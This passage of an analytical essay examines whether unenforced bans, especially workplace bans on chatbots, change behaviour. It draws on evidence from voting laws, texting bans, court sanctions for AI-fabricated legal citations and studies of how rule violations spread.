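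Some participants learned that the law favoured Morgan, and others that no court had settled the question. All of them knew that the police and courts would do nothing. Among the 361 people whose answers the researchers used, learning that the law favoured Morgan cut the share who insisted from 44% to 27% when the cat's life was at risk, but only from 66% to 64% in the prisoner's dilemma. The difference between the two drops, 15 percentage points, is the estimate of the focal effect, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

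The second experiment gave 92 law students a contract negotiation in which the two sides disagreed about the remedy for a breach. The legal default was the other side's remedy, but the parties were free to change it. When the students preferred any contract to none, the default reduced the share who insisted on their own remedy from 72% to 42%. When they preferred no contract to a bad one, the share fell from 90% to 78%, which could easily be chance in groups this small. The difference between the two versions was significant this time.

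Both results support the theory, but the choices were hypothetical and McAdams and Nadler deliberately picked situations in which the law would have little legitimacy. The law's lack of effect in the prisoner's dilemma therefore doesn't rule out that people sometimes obey out of respect, but it does suggest that an announcement alone achieves little when each person gains by breaking the rule whatever others do, as many secret users of AI probably would. Even in the dispute over the cat, the 97 participants who said they had chosen what they deserved paid almost no attention to the law.

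### Voting duties with symbolic fines

In 1951, five Swiss cantons (states) required citizens to vote and fined those who didn't, usually one franc, or less than a dollar. Four of the five later abolished the duty. Funk (2004), in *Is there an expressive function of Law?*, compared turnout in national parliamentary elections across all the cantons from 1951 to 1999, allowing for lasting differences between cantons and nationwide trends.

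Abolition lowered turnout by an average of 6 to 10 percentage points, depending on whether larger cantons were given more weight. Funk thought it unlikely that people had been voting to save a franc. Postal voting, which spares people a trip to the polling station, had no significant effect on turnout, so small savings of money or effort do not seem to have mattered much.

Individual cantons differed widely from the average. Turnout fell by 16 to 18 points in Aargau and by roughly 5 to 11 in Thurgau and St Gallen, but did not fall significantly in Zurich. In St Gallen a steep decline had begun before the repeal, so the canton may have repealed a duty that citizens were already ignoring. When Funk allowed each canton to follow its own trend, Aargau still showed a drop of about 14 points, but the effects elsewhere mostly disappeared. She cautioned that this test left too little variation to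 detect an effect reliably. Still, the best-known evidence that an almost unenforced law can change behaviour depends heavily on one canton.

The Swiss evidence also concerns a different kind of weak enforcement. Swiss officials knew who had not voted. They billed those people once a year or added the fine to their taxes, and in earlier times a district officer collected it at the door. In Becker's terms, the probability of punishment (p) was close to one and the penalty (F) was tiny, the reverse of a ban on private chatbot use that threatens dismissal. Funk acknowledged that the bill reminded people of their duty every year and that the collectors knew who the "sinners" were. In a small district, a visit from the officer could well have been worse than losing the franc.

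Zurich had raised its fine from one franc to ten while the duty to vote was still in force, and the higher fine was associated with lower turnout. Funk suggested that some citizens had felt guilty about paying a token fine but saw a substantial one as the price of not voting. She called the turnout result speculative because nearly all the variation in fines came from Zurich.

In 2015 the Indian state of Karnataka made voting compulsory in local elections, but it set no fine and deliberately did not enforce the law. Turnout rose by 6.5 to 14 percentage points, according to ScienceBlog's *Unenforced Voting Laws Can Still Boost Turnout*, which describes research by Shane Singh of the University of Georgia. The increase is harder to attribute to fear of officials, though neighbours can still see who goes to the polling station.

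Stronger penalties seem to achieve more while they last. The Swiss canton of Vaud punished non-voters severely from 1900 to 1970. In *Compulsory Voting, Habit Formation, and Political Participation*, Bechtel, Hangartner and Schmid estimate that this raised turnout in federal referendums by about 30 percentage points. The effect vanished soon after the repeal, so seventy years of compulsion left no lasting habit of voting. An employer likewise has little reason to expect staff who grudgingly give up chatbots to lose interest in them.

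### Texting at the wheel

Since 2007 most American states have banned texting while driving. Under primary enforcement, the police may stop a driver just for texting. Secondary enforcement makes punishment even less likely, because the police may penalise texting only after stopping the car for another reason.

In *Texting Bans and Fatal Accidents on Roadways*, Abouk and Adams (2013) compared road deaths across states before and after texting bans. They focused on single-vehicle crashes in which the driver was alone, because distraction is especially likely to cause these. Bans that covered all drivers and had primary enforcement reduced such accidents moderately, by 8% according to UWM, the authors' university. Bans with secondary enforcement had at best no effect. Even where bans reduced accidents, the number returned to near its former level within a few months.

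Abouk and Adams concluded that drivers had reacted to the announcement and then gone back to old habits. Drivers may have feared the police at first and later learned that the risk was small. A driver who values sending a message at $1 and faces a $100 fine will stop texting if she puts the chance of a ticket above 1%. After a few months in which nobody she knows has had one, her estimate may fall to 0.1%, and she will start again. The initial drop would then be ordinary deterrence based on a mistaken belief about the risk. The publicity may also have made drivers think about the danger for a while. But if the laws had changed what people considered acceptable, the improvement should have lasted longer. An employer who surveys staff a month after banning chatbots could easily mistake a similar temporary reaction for success.

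Some early figures were worse. The Highway Loss Data Institute, an American research body supported by insurers, reported in 2010 that collision claims had risen in most of four states after they banned texting. It suggested that drivers were holding their phones lower to hide them, taking their eyes further off the road. This is conjecture, because the institute counted insurance claims and did not observe drivers. But Abouk also told UWM that drivers keep their phones where nobody can see them, and this could plausibly cancel out a ban's benefit. If a ban cut texting by 20% but made each remaining message 25% more dangerous, the number of crashes would not change.

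Accident figures therefore can't show how many drivers obeyed. In *Driver cellphone and texting bans in the United States*, McCartt, Kidd and Teoh (2014) reviewed the research and concluded that the effect of texting bans on texting was unknown. Bans on hand-held calls, by contrast, had reduced hand-held phone use over the long term. NHTSA, the American road safety agency, estimates that hand-held use falls by about 50% shortly after such laws take effect. According to NRSPP, an Australian road safety organisation, Motao Zhu and other researchers suggested that the two kinds of ban differ because police can more easily spot a phone at a driver's ear than one in a lap.

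Calls also differ from texts in that a driver who may not hold a phone can often talk hands-free, so bans on handheld calls required drivers to give up less. McCartt and colleagues noted that drivers in states with these bans reported more hands-free use. They also reported less phone use overall, so they had not just replaced handheld calls with hands-free ones. Bans on all phone use by teenage drivers did not measurably reduce their phone use. These bans leave no hands-free alternative, and police have to guess a driver's age from a distance to enforce them.

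Later research on crashes is more encouraging. Reagan (2021), in *Review of recent literature on the effectiveness of distracted driving laws*, examined 16 studies published between 2015 and 2020 and judged that five national ones had adequate methods and comparable measures. Across those five, a ban on texting or hand-held phones was associated with an average reduction of 5.8% in fatal crashes or deaths. Four of the five also estimated the effect of hand-held bans with primary enforcement, for which the average reduction was 12.2%.

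Reagan pointed out that one study with implausibly large estimates inflated both averages. Without it, they fall to about 2.8% and 7.9%. The gap between bans in general and those with primary enforcement remains, but Reagan did not consider even the full set of studies strong evidence that the laws caused the reductions. None of the studies compared drivers affected by a ban with similar, unaffected drivers in the same state. States that pass strict phone laws may also be improving road safety in other ways.

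### Visibility, temptation and prior support

The contrast between calls and texts suggests that visible violations are easier to reduce, but some laws have also changed private behaviour. In 2015 South Korea passed an anti-graft law that capped acceptable gifts at 50,000 won, about $45, in a culture where people gave lavish presents to teachers, officials and clients. Spending on gifts soon fell, even though people exchange gifts willingly and in private. In *Can Laws Send the Right Message*, Roy (2025) argues that South Koreans strongly expect one another to obey the law, so they could stop giving lavish gifts without seeming disrespectful. Givers also saved money by complying, whereas most employees lose time by obeying a ban on chatbots.

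People may ignore a prohibition even when obeying it would save them money. India made dowry, the money and gifts that a bride's family gives the groom's, a crime in the 1960s. Six decades later the law seems to have had little effect, although dowry is expensive for the bride's family. Like Nadler, Roy emphasises the groups that people belong to. For marriage the relevant group is the family and community, and at work it is usually colleagues. An employee whose whole team drafts with AI will probably learn more about what is acceptable from the team than from the company handbook.

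Temptation is the least well tested of these influences. Voters who stay at home save some time but gain little else, whereas a driver who hides a phone gets an answer at once and a worker with a forbidden chatbot may save hours every week. These comparisons involve different people and different laws, so they can't isolate temptation's effect. The dispute over the cat comes closer, because McAdams and Nadler changed only what happened when both sides insisted. But that change affected the need to coordinate as well as the reward for breaking the law.

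There is better evidence that prior support matters. In Funk's data, the cantons with the highest turnout before repeal lost the most voters afterwards. The correlation was above 0.9, but there were only four cantons. This pattern makes sense if the duty to vote had sustained a habit that most citizens already approved of. In a laboratory experiment in *Why People Obey the Law* (2002), people could contribute to a common good or leave it to others. Severe penalties almost eliminated free-riding, but people also obeyed a rule with mild penalties if they had accepted it in a referendum. The vote led them to expect others to cooperate, and those who expected this tended to cooperate themselves. A software project's vote on AI-generated code might have a similar effect.

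People also have to know what the rule is. Roy cites a 2008 German survey in which fewer than half of respondents had heard of a comprehensive workplace harassment policy introduced two years earlier. British employees who said they knew the law on sexual harassment inferred its details from what they saw at work, so those in offices where harassment was common were less likely to think it illegal. Similarly, a new employee in an office where everyone uses a chatbot could assume that the company allows it.

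## Punishment and liability after a violation comes to light

People can lose their jobs for breaking a ban that nobody monitors, because violations sometimes cause problems that reveal them. An employee might use a forbidden chatbot unnoticed until, weeks later, a customer complains, confidential data leaks, or a reader looks up a cited source that doesn't exist. Someone asks how it happened and discovers that the employee used the chatbot. The ban may have had no effect until then, but it now gives the employer grounds for punishment.

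The best-documented cases come from American courts, since lawyers must cite earlier decisions and chatbots sometimes invent them. From June 2023, the law firm Butler Snow required its lawyers to get written permission before using AI tools such as ChatGPT for research. In May 2025, a partner defending a former head of Alabama's prisons asked ChatGPT for supporting cases without permission and added them to two motions without checking them. Nobody at the firm noticed. The opposing party, a prisoner, told the court that five citations looked false, and the judge could not find them. Four days after the complaint, the partner's team admitted what he had done. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama publicly reprimanded him and two colleagues, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar.

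The judge relied on the court's inherent authority because the main federal rule on false filings doesn't cover motions of this kind and Alabama's ethics rule forbids only knowing falsehoods. Using that authority required bad faith or something close to it. The firm's policy mattered as evidence because the partner admitted he had known about it, and the judge treated his disregard of the firm's controls as a sign of extreme recklessness. The Beijing insurer that dismissed Ms Wu had no express rule of this kind to cite and lost its case.

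### What the threat deters

When nobody monitors use directly, the detection probability p is the product of two other chances. The expected sanction becomes

q × t × F

where q now stands for the chance that the use causes visible harm, t for the chance that someone traces the harm to AI, and F, as before, for the sanction.

Suppose a lawyer has a forbidden chatbot draft a brief with 20 citations. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1, the default model in late 2025, got 6.57% of its citations wrong, either inventing a case or attaching the wrong name to a real one. If the errors are independent, her brief has a 74% chance of containing at least one. If opponents and judges notice the errors in half of such briefs, q is 37%. With t at 80% and F at $10,000, her expected sanction is about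 $3,000. A colleague who uses the same chatbot but checks every citation and catches 99% of the bad ones has a q of about 0.65% and an expected sanction of about $50.

If the chatbot saves each of them $1,500 worth of time and checking uses up $600 of it, the careless lawyer loses on average, while the careful one still gains about $850 by breaking the rule. With these numbers, checking is more profitable than carelessness once F exceeds roughly $2,000, but F would have to exceed $170,000 before the careful lawyer gave up the chatbot. The threat therefore deters careless use far more than it deters use in general. That may be good enough if the purpose is to keep false citations out of court, but not if it is to keep client data away from chatbot companies, because an upload seldom causes visible harm.

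Some errors are also much easier to trace to AI than others. An invented case almost certainly came from AI, whereas a wrong figure in a sales forecast looks like ordinary human error. A rule against the harm itself avoids this problem because nobody has to prove that AI was used. According to Bloomberg Law's *Mississippi Lawyer to Pay $20,000, Take CLE for AI Missteps* (2025), a federal judge only strongly suspected that a lawyer had used AI, but could still impose a sanction of more than $20,000 for fabricated citations, since lawyers must make a reasonable inquiry whatever tools they use.

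The threat of sanctions doesn't seem to have worked very well so far. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker of court matters involving AI hallucinations, which had reached 2,203 entries, more than half of them (1,264) from 2026. The Alabama judge had already concluded that reprimands and modest fines were not deterring lawyers. But lawyers' use of AI has probably grown too, and opponents now know what to look for, so the count can't show how many false citations the sanctions prevented.

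Some lawyers also didn't understand the risk. In a Chicago case from 2025, a lawyer said she knew that ChatGPT could "hallucinate" but not that it could make up an entire case. Someone who believes that q is close to zero won't respond to a larger F, so a clear warning might do more than a heavier fine. Even well-informed lawyers may face a smaller q if the errors become subtler. In 933 of the matters on the tracker, a filing cited a real authority for a claim that the authority didn't support, which an opponent can discover only by reading the case. Automated checking could raise q again. The best system that Liu and colleagues tested found 84% of the errors in their collection, although it also raised many false alarms.

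### Signed promises

A rule-maker who can't detect violations can ask people to sign an attestation, a statement that they have followed the rule. This doesn't make AI use any easier to detect, but if it comes to light, anyone who signed has also lied, and the lie may carry a heavier penalty than the use.

An attestation also removes the excuse of ignorance. A lawyer who never looked up a citation can say she didn't know it was false, which is why the Alabama judge doubted that the state's ethics rule applied. If she had signed a statement that she had checked every citation, she would have known that the statement was false. Courts are moving toward requiring such statements. Demir reports that Texas has proposed that anyone who signs a filing should vouch that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change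 to one state's court rules that requires filings to include verification that the cited authorities exist.

Anyone with access to a legal database can test these promises, because they concern the finished document. A promise not to have used AI at all is much harder to test, and only a confession, a colleague's report or a stray record is likely to expose a false one. For the careful lawyer in the example, q × t is about 0.5%, so even an extra $50,000 penalty for lying adds only about $260 to the expected sanction. Such an attestation probably works mainly through conscience, since some people who would quietly ignore a rule will hesitate to sign a lie.

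That effect weakens when signing becomes routine. In Illinois, a lawyer's signature on a filing already certifies that the signer has read it and made a reasonable inquiry. In the Chicago case, an assistant filed the documents from a template containing the lead partner's electronic signature. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, favours making lawyers declare that they understand AI's fallibility, but expects some of them to sign dutifully and still file a tainted brief.

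### The Rite Aid order

Regulators use sworn statements for the same reason. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to look for suspected shoplifters. Customers didn't know, and the company had told or encouraged employees to keep quiet. The harm was still visible, because the system produced thousands of false matches, and staff who trusted them followed customers, searched them or accused them in front of their families.

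The settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance in its shops for five years. The company also had to delete the images within 45 days, along with any models or algorithms derived from them, and confirm the deletion in a statement made under penalty of perjury. A false statement could therefore lead to prosecution if a copy surfaced. In 2021 the FTC had imposed a similar duty on Everalbum, a photo app that trained a face-recognition model on its users' pictures without proper consent.

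But somebody has to find the copy first. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) explains that outsiders can't readily confirm that a company has deleted a model, because someone can copy its weights quickly and further training can make a derivative hard to recognise. Rite Aid also had to tell third parties to delete their material, and copies might survive with them too. The order did require outside assessments, but these were of the company's information security programme. It also required another attestation, an annual certificate of compliance from the chief executive.

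The ban on use is easier to check than the deletion, since cameras, vendors and shop staff all leave evidence. But the ban may have required little change. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier, according to Fox Business' *FTC bans Rite Aid's use of AI facial recognition*. If so, the company's later abstention is poor evidence that the order changed its behaviour. The FTC had reason not to rely on promises alone, because it also accused Rite Aid of violating a 2010 data security order. The company had allegedly carried out many security checks on its suppliers orally and kept no supporting documents, among other alleged failings.

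### How a ban moves the blame

An institution with a ban can say that an employee who broke it acted against instructions. This defence worked for the law firm Butler Snow after its lawyers filed citations fabricated by AI. The judge found that the firm had "acted reasonably" and sanctioned three of its lawyers instead. Two of them hadn't known about the AI use but were at fault because they had checked nothing. In its defence, the firm could also point out that it had paid outside lawyers to verify more than 2,400 citations in 330 earlier filings, and that they had found no other fabrications.

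Goldberg Segalla, the firm in the Chicago case, had less success. It was trying to overturn a $24 million verdict against the city's housing authority over lead poisoning in two children, and its main motion relied on a case that ChatGPT had invented. The firm fired the partner who had used the chatbot. The lead partner, who had signed the motion, told the court that the firm prohibited AI and that he'd had no reason to suspect anyone had used it. In *Jordan v. CHA* (2025), the Circuit Court of Cook County rejected this defence and ordered him to pay $10,000 and the firm to pay $49,500. It did not sanction the partner who had used ChatGPT, partly because the Illinois rule covers only the person who signs and partly because she had already lost her job.

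The details make the ban look like an even weaker excuse. The firm had required prior approval for any use of AI since July 2023, but on 12 March 2025 it began allowing AI if lawyers reviewed the output. It filed the motion five days later, although some of the drafting may have come before the change. The lead partner insisted three times that only one citation was false. The other side then identified fourteen places where the motion misrepresented real cases. Across three filings, the firm attributed just two false citations to its former partner's use of AI and left the remaining errors unexplained. Blaming a forbidden tool was convenient for the firm, but the problem looks like a much wider failure to read the cases.

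Courts sometimes hold a lawyer's firm or supervisor partly responsible. In June 2026, a New York appellate court fined a lawyer $8,000 and his firm $2,500 over invented citations, as Mealey's reported in *AI-Fake Cites Net New York Attorney, Firm $10,500 In Sanctions* (2026). A federal judge in California fined a lawyer $1,001 mainly for failing to supervise a colleague, a sanction that Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) describes as apparently rare.

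Where courts or regulators accept a ban as a defence, an employer may want one even if it expects staff to ignore it. The firm benefits from the time staff save by using AI, and it can disown whoever is responsible if something goes wrong. Nothing in the Alabama or Chicago orders suggests that either firm planned this. The incentive is strongest for employers that set workloads their staff can't manage without AI.

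### Who gets punished

Suppose 600 of a company's 1,000 employees use a forbidden chatbot and three of them lose their jobs over it in a year. They may have been caught by chance, because a client noticed an error their chatbot made, or a manager may have singled them out. A manager who knows of thirty users could report only the one who argues with her, using the ban as a respectable reason to get rid of him.

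Whether a lawyer's false citations are discovered depends largely on the opposing lawyer. The judge in Chicago wrote that none of the false citations would have come to light without the work of the children's lawyer, who spent 59.5 hours on them and had a $24 million verdict to protect. In a small dispute, nobody might have checked the same motion.

The penalties also vary. The day before the lawyer fired by Goldberg Segalla appeared in that case, another Cook County judge fined her $10 for a motion with about twelve invalid citations, although she also agreed to pay the other side's legal fees. A judge in Maine ordered a lawyer only to take a course and create clear procedures at her firm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026). At the other extreme, a federal judge in New York ended a case because a lawyer kept answering requests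 for corrections with more fake citations, as Ars Technica reported in *Lawyer sets new standard for abuse of AI; judge tosses case* (2026). His persistence explains that severity, but the gap between a $10 fine and the removal of three lawyers over five citations is hard to justify.

Most of the firms caught are small. Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the firms involved were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. Selective enforcement may explain this, but small firms may also file more false citations, because there are many of them and they may have less time and fewer staff to check their citations. Large firms have been caught too, and AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* notes that Sullivan & Cromwell, one of New York's most prestigious, apologised to a federal judge in 2026 for a filing full of AI errors.

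Punishment can be rare and still fair. Passengers accept occasional ticket inspections because everyone knows they have to pay and anyone might be checked. In the earlier example, the careless lawyer is nearly sixty times as likely to be sanctioned as the careful one, so punishment falls mostly on the people who took the greater risk. Publicizing a punishment helps by teaching others what the rule means in practice. The Alabama judge ordered the reprimand to be published. In Pennsylvania, another judge made a lawyer share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group as a "lesson", according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026).

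This defence works only if the penalty is tolerable to the person punished. If each violator gains $500 and an employer catches one in a hundred, the fine has to exceed $50,000 to deter violations, and the one who is caught pays it for something the other ninety-nine also did. People must also have known the rule and accepted it. Butler Snow had emailed its policy to every lawyer, and nobody in the Alabama case defended citing cases that don't exist. When most of the staff and their managers ignore an office ban on chatbots, they haven't accepted it, and an employee fired under it can reasonably object that her colleagues did the same thing and kept their jobs.

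## How widespread violation weakens a rule

A chatbot ban that most of an office ignores may do damage even if nobody loses a job over it. Critics often say that unenforced rules erode legitimacy, which can mean three different things. People who used to obey the ban may stop, staff may take the employer's next announcement less seriously, or people may start to break other rules, such as those on expenses or customer data. The evidence for the first effect is much better than the evidence for the other two.

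### Why people stop reporting violations

Louis XIII of France outlawed duelling in 1626, and he and Louis XIV even executed officers for it. French officers still fought about 10,000 duels in the last thirty years of Louis XIV's reign, and more than 4,000 men died. The authorities saw few of these duels themselves and relied on reports from participants and witnesses, many of whom thought duelling honourable. *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2014) uses the example to introduce a model of what happens when a law conflicts with custom.

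In the model, a law is a cap on some behaviour, such as the share of its sales that a firm hides from the tax office. Each firm has a preferred level, and it commits to a level before it meets a randomly chosen business partner. Both partners do better if their levels are similar, because trade is awkward when only one side keeps honest books. The authorities have a low probability of detecting a violation. If they miss it, the partner, who can see it, decides whether to report it. A report brings a fine and forces the violator down to the cap.

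A law-abiding partner always reports, since this brings the other firm's behaviour closer to her own and reduces the harm to everyone. A partner who is also over the cap keeps quiet, because investigators would discover her violation too. If the fine is below a certain level, the same law can therefore lead to either full compliance or widespread violation. A lone violator is certain to meet someone who will report him, but when half of the firms are over the cap, half of his possible partners will say nothing, and he may take the risk.

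In a large population, tightening the cap makes the people who still obey it behave better, but it also leads more people to exceed it, so average behaviour can get worse.

The speed of the change also matters. Suppose firms commonly hide 60% of their cash sales, and the government lowers the cap on hidden sales from 60% to 10% overnight. Established firms are allowed to keep to the old cap, so they are free to report newcomers who break the new one. But a reported newcomer would have to drop to 10%, making it a poor match for a partner at 60%. So the established firms keep quiet, and the newcomers, expecting this, all ignore the new law. Some later newcomers obey, but violation never disappears. If the government instead lowers the cap a few points at a time, each group of newcomers loses little by obeying, and the next group regards their behaviour as normal. The cap can eventually reach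 10% with everyone complying at each step.

In a summary for the economics website VoxEU, Acemoglu and Jackson cite smoking, which governments banned first in places such as restaurants and cinemas and later in offices. But Gulati's doubt about whether opinion or the law changed first applies here too.

The formal proof applies only when people care far more about matching their partners than about their own preferences, each group looks only to the one before it, and the authorities detect few violations, but more than none. A firm could try to tighten its rules gradually by first barring customer data from chatbots, then barring unapproved tools, and only later restricting particular tasks. This might work where colleagues draft documents together and can see how the others write. Colleagues can't report chatbot use that happens in private, so there gradual tightening has no reporting to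 preserve. Reporting is also weaker if enthusiasts choose to work with one another, much as duellists did.

### A worked illustration

A small calculation shows how much can depend on reporting. It uses invented numbers and is simpler than Acemoglu and Jackson's model. Let the benefits that people would get from breaking a rule be spread evenly from 0 to 1. A person obeys if her benefit is smaller than the obligation she feels, e, plus the sanction she expects. Because the benefits are spread evenly, the share of people who comply, c, equals that threshold:

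c = e + F × (p + r × c)

F is again the sanction, and p now covers only detection by the authority itself. r is the chance that peers would report a violation if all of them complied. When only a share c of them comply, that chance falls to r × c.

Suppose F = 0.8, r = 0.5, e = 0.2 and p = 0, so the authority detects no violations itself. The equation becomes c = 0.2 + 0.4c, which gives a compliance rate of one third. Without peer reporting, 20% would comply, so the fear of being reported by colleagues adds about 13 percentage points.

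This assumes that the obligation people feel is fixed. If they feel bound only to the extent that others comply, e might be 0.2c, which is still 0.2 when everyone obeys. Then c = 0.2c + 0.4c = 0.6c, which holds only when c is zero. If compliance starts at one third, it drops to 20% in the next round, then to 12% and 7%. It also falls toward zero if everyone obeys at first, but takes longer.

Modest changes to the assumptions prevent the rule from dying out. If the authority detects 5% of violations, compliance settles at 10%. If half of the original obligation is unconditional, so that e is 0.1 + 0.1c, compliance settles at 20% even with no central detection. So whether an ignored rule weakens or dies out depends heavily on how much people's sense of obligation follows what others do.

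Laboratory results suggest that violation weakens a rule to a large extent, but not completely. Goerg, Himmler and König (2024), in *Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers*, asked participants in Berlin to report which of six dice on a screen was marked. The number they reported was their pay in euros, and nobody punished them for lying. Before reporting, each participant saw what one earlier participant had done. Of those who saw an honest example, 36% told the truth, compared with 16% of those who saw a dishonest one. In another experiment with the same task, the shares were 60% and 33%.

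Goerg and colleagues also had other people rate how appropriate each report would be, and used the ratings to estimate how much weight participants gave to behaving appropriately relative to money. Seeing a dishonest example cut the estimated weight by 46%, although the drop was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.067). The result fits Bénabou and Tirole's prediction that stigma fades as violations become common. Still, some people stayed honest after watching a stranger lie and get paid for it, which makes a complete collapse of honesty less plausible.

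### The rule-maker's authority

An employer that can't detect AI use depends almost entirely on people's willingness to obey, so it has a lot to lose if they stop respecting it. The psychologist Tom Tyler has long argued that people comply more because they see authority as legitimate than because they fear punishment. *Flouting the Law* (Nadler, 2005) reports his finding that people who felt obliged to obey the law in general were more likely to follow everyday rules on littering, noise and parking. Tyler's essay *Obeying the Law in America* cites a review of research on American drug use, which found that people's estimates of their chances of being caught and punished explained only about 5% of the variation in how much they used drugs.

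These findings are correlations, and they may arise because careful people both respect the law and take their litter home. Tyler's broader theory is that fair treatment by the police and courts builds legitimacy, which then leads people to comply. *Procedural justice and legal compliance* (Nagin and Telep, 2020) argues that research has not shown that fair treatment by the police makes people obey the law more. It does report encouraging evidence that training in fair treatment changes police officers' attitudes, and that community policing based on fair treatment improves citizens' opinions of the police, but better opinions don't necessarily mean fewer crimes.

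An employer that misses nearly every violation can still be fair to the few people it catches by listening to them and treating them consistently. If Tyler is right, such an employer might keep much of its authority.

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller listed eight requirements for a system of law, one of which is that officials must follow the rules they have declared. He thought that a government in effect assures citizens that it will judge them by its published rules, and that this assurance is part of why they owe it obedience. If officials routinely apply some other standard, that reason for obedience disappears.

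On this view, how officials respond to the violations they know of matters more than how many they miss. A conference that rarely learns who used a chatbot still upholds its rule if it acts on every proven case. A manager fails to uphold the rule if she praises fast work that she knows came from a forbidden chatbot, or reports only the employee who argues with her. Staff who believe that executives are exempt also object that their organization is not applying its own rule. Fuller also objected to rules that people cannot follow, because officials must then either punish them unjustly or ignore violations and so weaken respect for the law.

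Fuller explained why people would be justified in losing respect for such a rule-maker, but he did not measure whether they do. The research on police and courts doesn't settle whether employees lose respect for an employer whose ban is ignored.

### Breaking other rules

People used to say that Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, had brought the whole legal system into disrepute. In 1975 the legal historian Lawrence Friedman asked how much such laws had eroded respect for the legal system, and with what consequences. Thirty years later Nadler ran three experiments to test the idea, having found no earlier ones.

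In the first experiment, 98 students read newspaper stories about three laws, including one that lets the government seize property. Half of them read versions that made the laws seem unjust. All the students then estimated, in what they thought was a separate study, how likely they were to break various everyday laws. Those who had read about unjust laws gave higher estimates overall, by about 0.4 standard deviations, with the clearest difference for copying software illegally. However, the students were only predicting their own behaviour, and they faced no consequences for exaggerating their willingness to break the law.

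The other two experiments used mock jurors. Participants read about a young man who walked away while his friend was attacking a girl. The friend then murdered her. Some participants learned that the young man had gone to prison for a year, and others that he had escaped punishment. All of them then judged a homeless man who had plainly stolen a shopping cart and faced life in prison because of two earlier convictions. Anyone who acquitted him was defying the judge's instructions.

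Among 228 students, 43% acquitted the defendant after reading that the young man went unpunished and 41% after reading that the young man went to prison, so there was no overall effect. Women acquitted more often after the unpunished case and men less often, which Nadler had not expected. In an online experiment with 149 adults, 39% acquitted after the unpunished case and 16% after the prison case, a significant difference. In a comparison group that hadn't read about the young man, 24% acquitted. Neither of the other groups differed significantly from this one, so we can't tell from the experiment whether injustice encouraged defiance or justice discouraged it.

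Sympathy could also explain the online result. Someone who has just read that a much worse man went free may find a life sentence for stealing a shopping cart even more outrageous, and acquit for that reason without losing respect for the law in general.

Nadler was also studying injustice, not weak enforcement. The unpunished young man is the closest match to an undetected violator, but most people in her pilot test thought he deserved prison. Few employees would judge a colleague that harshly for polishing a memo with a chatbot. If employees think the ban is unjust, the first experiment is more relevant, and stricter enforcement might do more harm to other rules than leaving enforcement as it is.

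### Graffiti, litter and stolen pens

Researchers have studied weak enforcement more directly by making violations visible. According to the "broken windows" theory, signs of petty disorder encourage more disorder and eventually serious crime. *The spreading of disorder* (Keizer, 2010) describes six field experiments on the theory in the Dutch city of Groningen, which Keizer and two colleagues first published in *Science* in 2008. In one, people collecting their bicycles from an alley found a flyer attached to the handlebars. When the walls were clean, 33% littered by dropping the flyer or hanging it on another bicycle, compared with 69% when graffiti covered the walls beside a sign forbidding it.

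In the experiment most like an office ban, a sticker in a car park asked people to return their shopping carts, but nobody enforced the request. Leaving four abandoned carts there raised littering from 30% to 58%. In another experiment, an envelope visibly containing a €5 note stuck out of a mailbox. The share of passers-by who stole it rose from 13% to 27% when the mailbox had graffiti on it, and to 25% when there was litter on the ground.

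Keizer argued that people who see others behaving badly care less about behaving properly themselves, and so act more for convenience or gain. He thought it unlikely that they were inferring that the police were lax, because police in Groningen generally tolerated littering but not theft.

Later results have been much less dramatic. *Broken windows, mediocre methods, and substandard statistics* lists confounding factors, biased observers and a lack of scoring protocols among the flaws in these experiments. Lanfear (2017), in *Disorder in the Neighborhood*, repeated the envelope experiment in Seattle with 2,786 observations of passers-by. A letter containing $5 was stolen by 1.8% of them when there was litter and graffiti nearby and by 1.6% in clean surroundings. Only 47 people stole a letter, so the estimate is imprecise, but it is hard to reconcile with a doubling of theft. Disorder did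 reduce the share who picked up the letter and mailed it, from 10% to 6%. Passers-by may have felt less inclined to help, or the litter may have made the letter harder to notice.

Other replications fall in between. Lanfear reports that researchers who repeated the experiments near two German university dormitories broadly confirmed the original findings. Volker (2017), in *Revisiting Broken Windows*, ran 84 field experiments with 12,528 people in 33 Dutch neighbourhoods and found smaller effects than the original ones. Northeastern University (2019) reported that its researchers had pooled nearly 300 studies and found little evidence that neighbourhood disorder causes serious crime.

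Goerg and colleagues may have found part of the reason for these mixed results, because in their experiments a bad example spread mainly to similar rules. Participants first watched someone lie or tell the truth about the dice. Some then had to say which side of a screen showed more dots, although the wrong answer often paid better. Seeing a liar raised their violations from 52% to 72%. Others guided a figure through traffic lights and lost money while they waited at red. Their violations rose only from 55% to 61%, which could easily be chance. Independent raters had judged the dots rule to be more like the dice rule than the traffic rule was.

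The researchers then hired 99 people to catalogue books for a university library. Before starting, 49 of them spent 25 minutes collecting details from texts about celebrities who had evaded tax or been accused of it. Fourteen of these 49 stole at least one pen from the desk, compared with one of the other 50. Both groups catalogued about the same number of books. The workers did not rate the rules themselves, but people in a separate survey considered tax evasion more similar to stealing at work than to slacking. By analogy, seeing colleagues ignore an AI ban should weaken rules on software and data more than it makes people lazy.

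Acemoglu and Jackson describe how violations of one rule can weaken another without reducing respect for it, because people who break the first are reluctant to report those who break the second. For example, an employee who secretly uses a chatbot may see a colleague upload a customer list to one. If she reports him, the firm may examine her computer too, so she says nothing. In an extension of their model with two laws, a very strict second law increases violations of the first, because fewer people can report anyone without risking punishment themselves. A moderate second law has the opposite effect, because people obey it partly so that they can safely report others.

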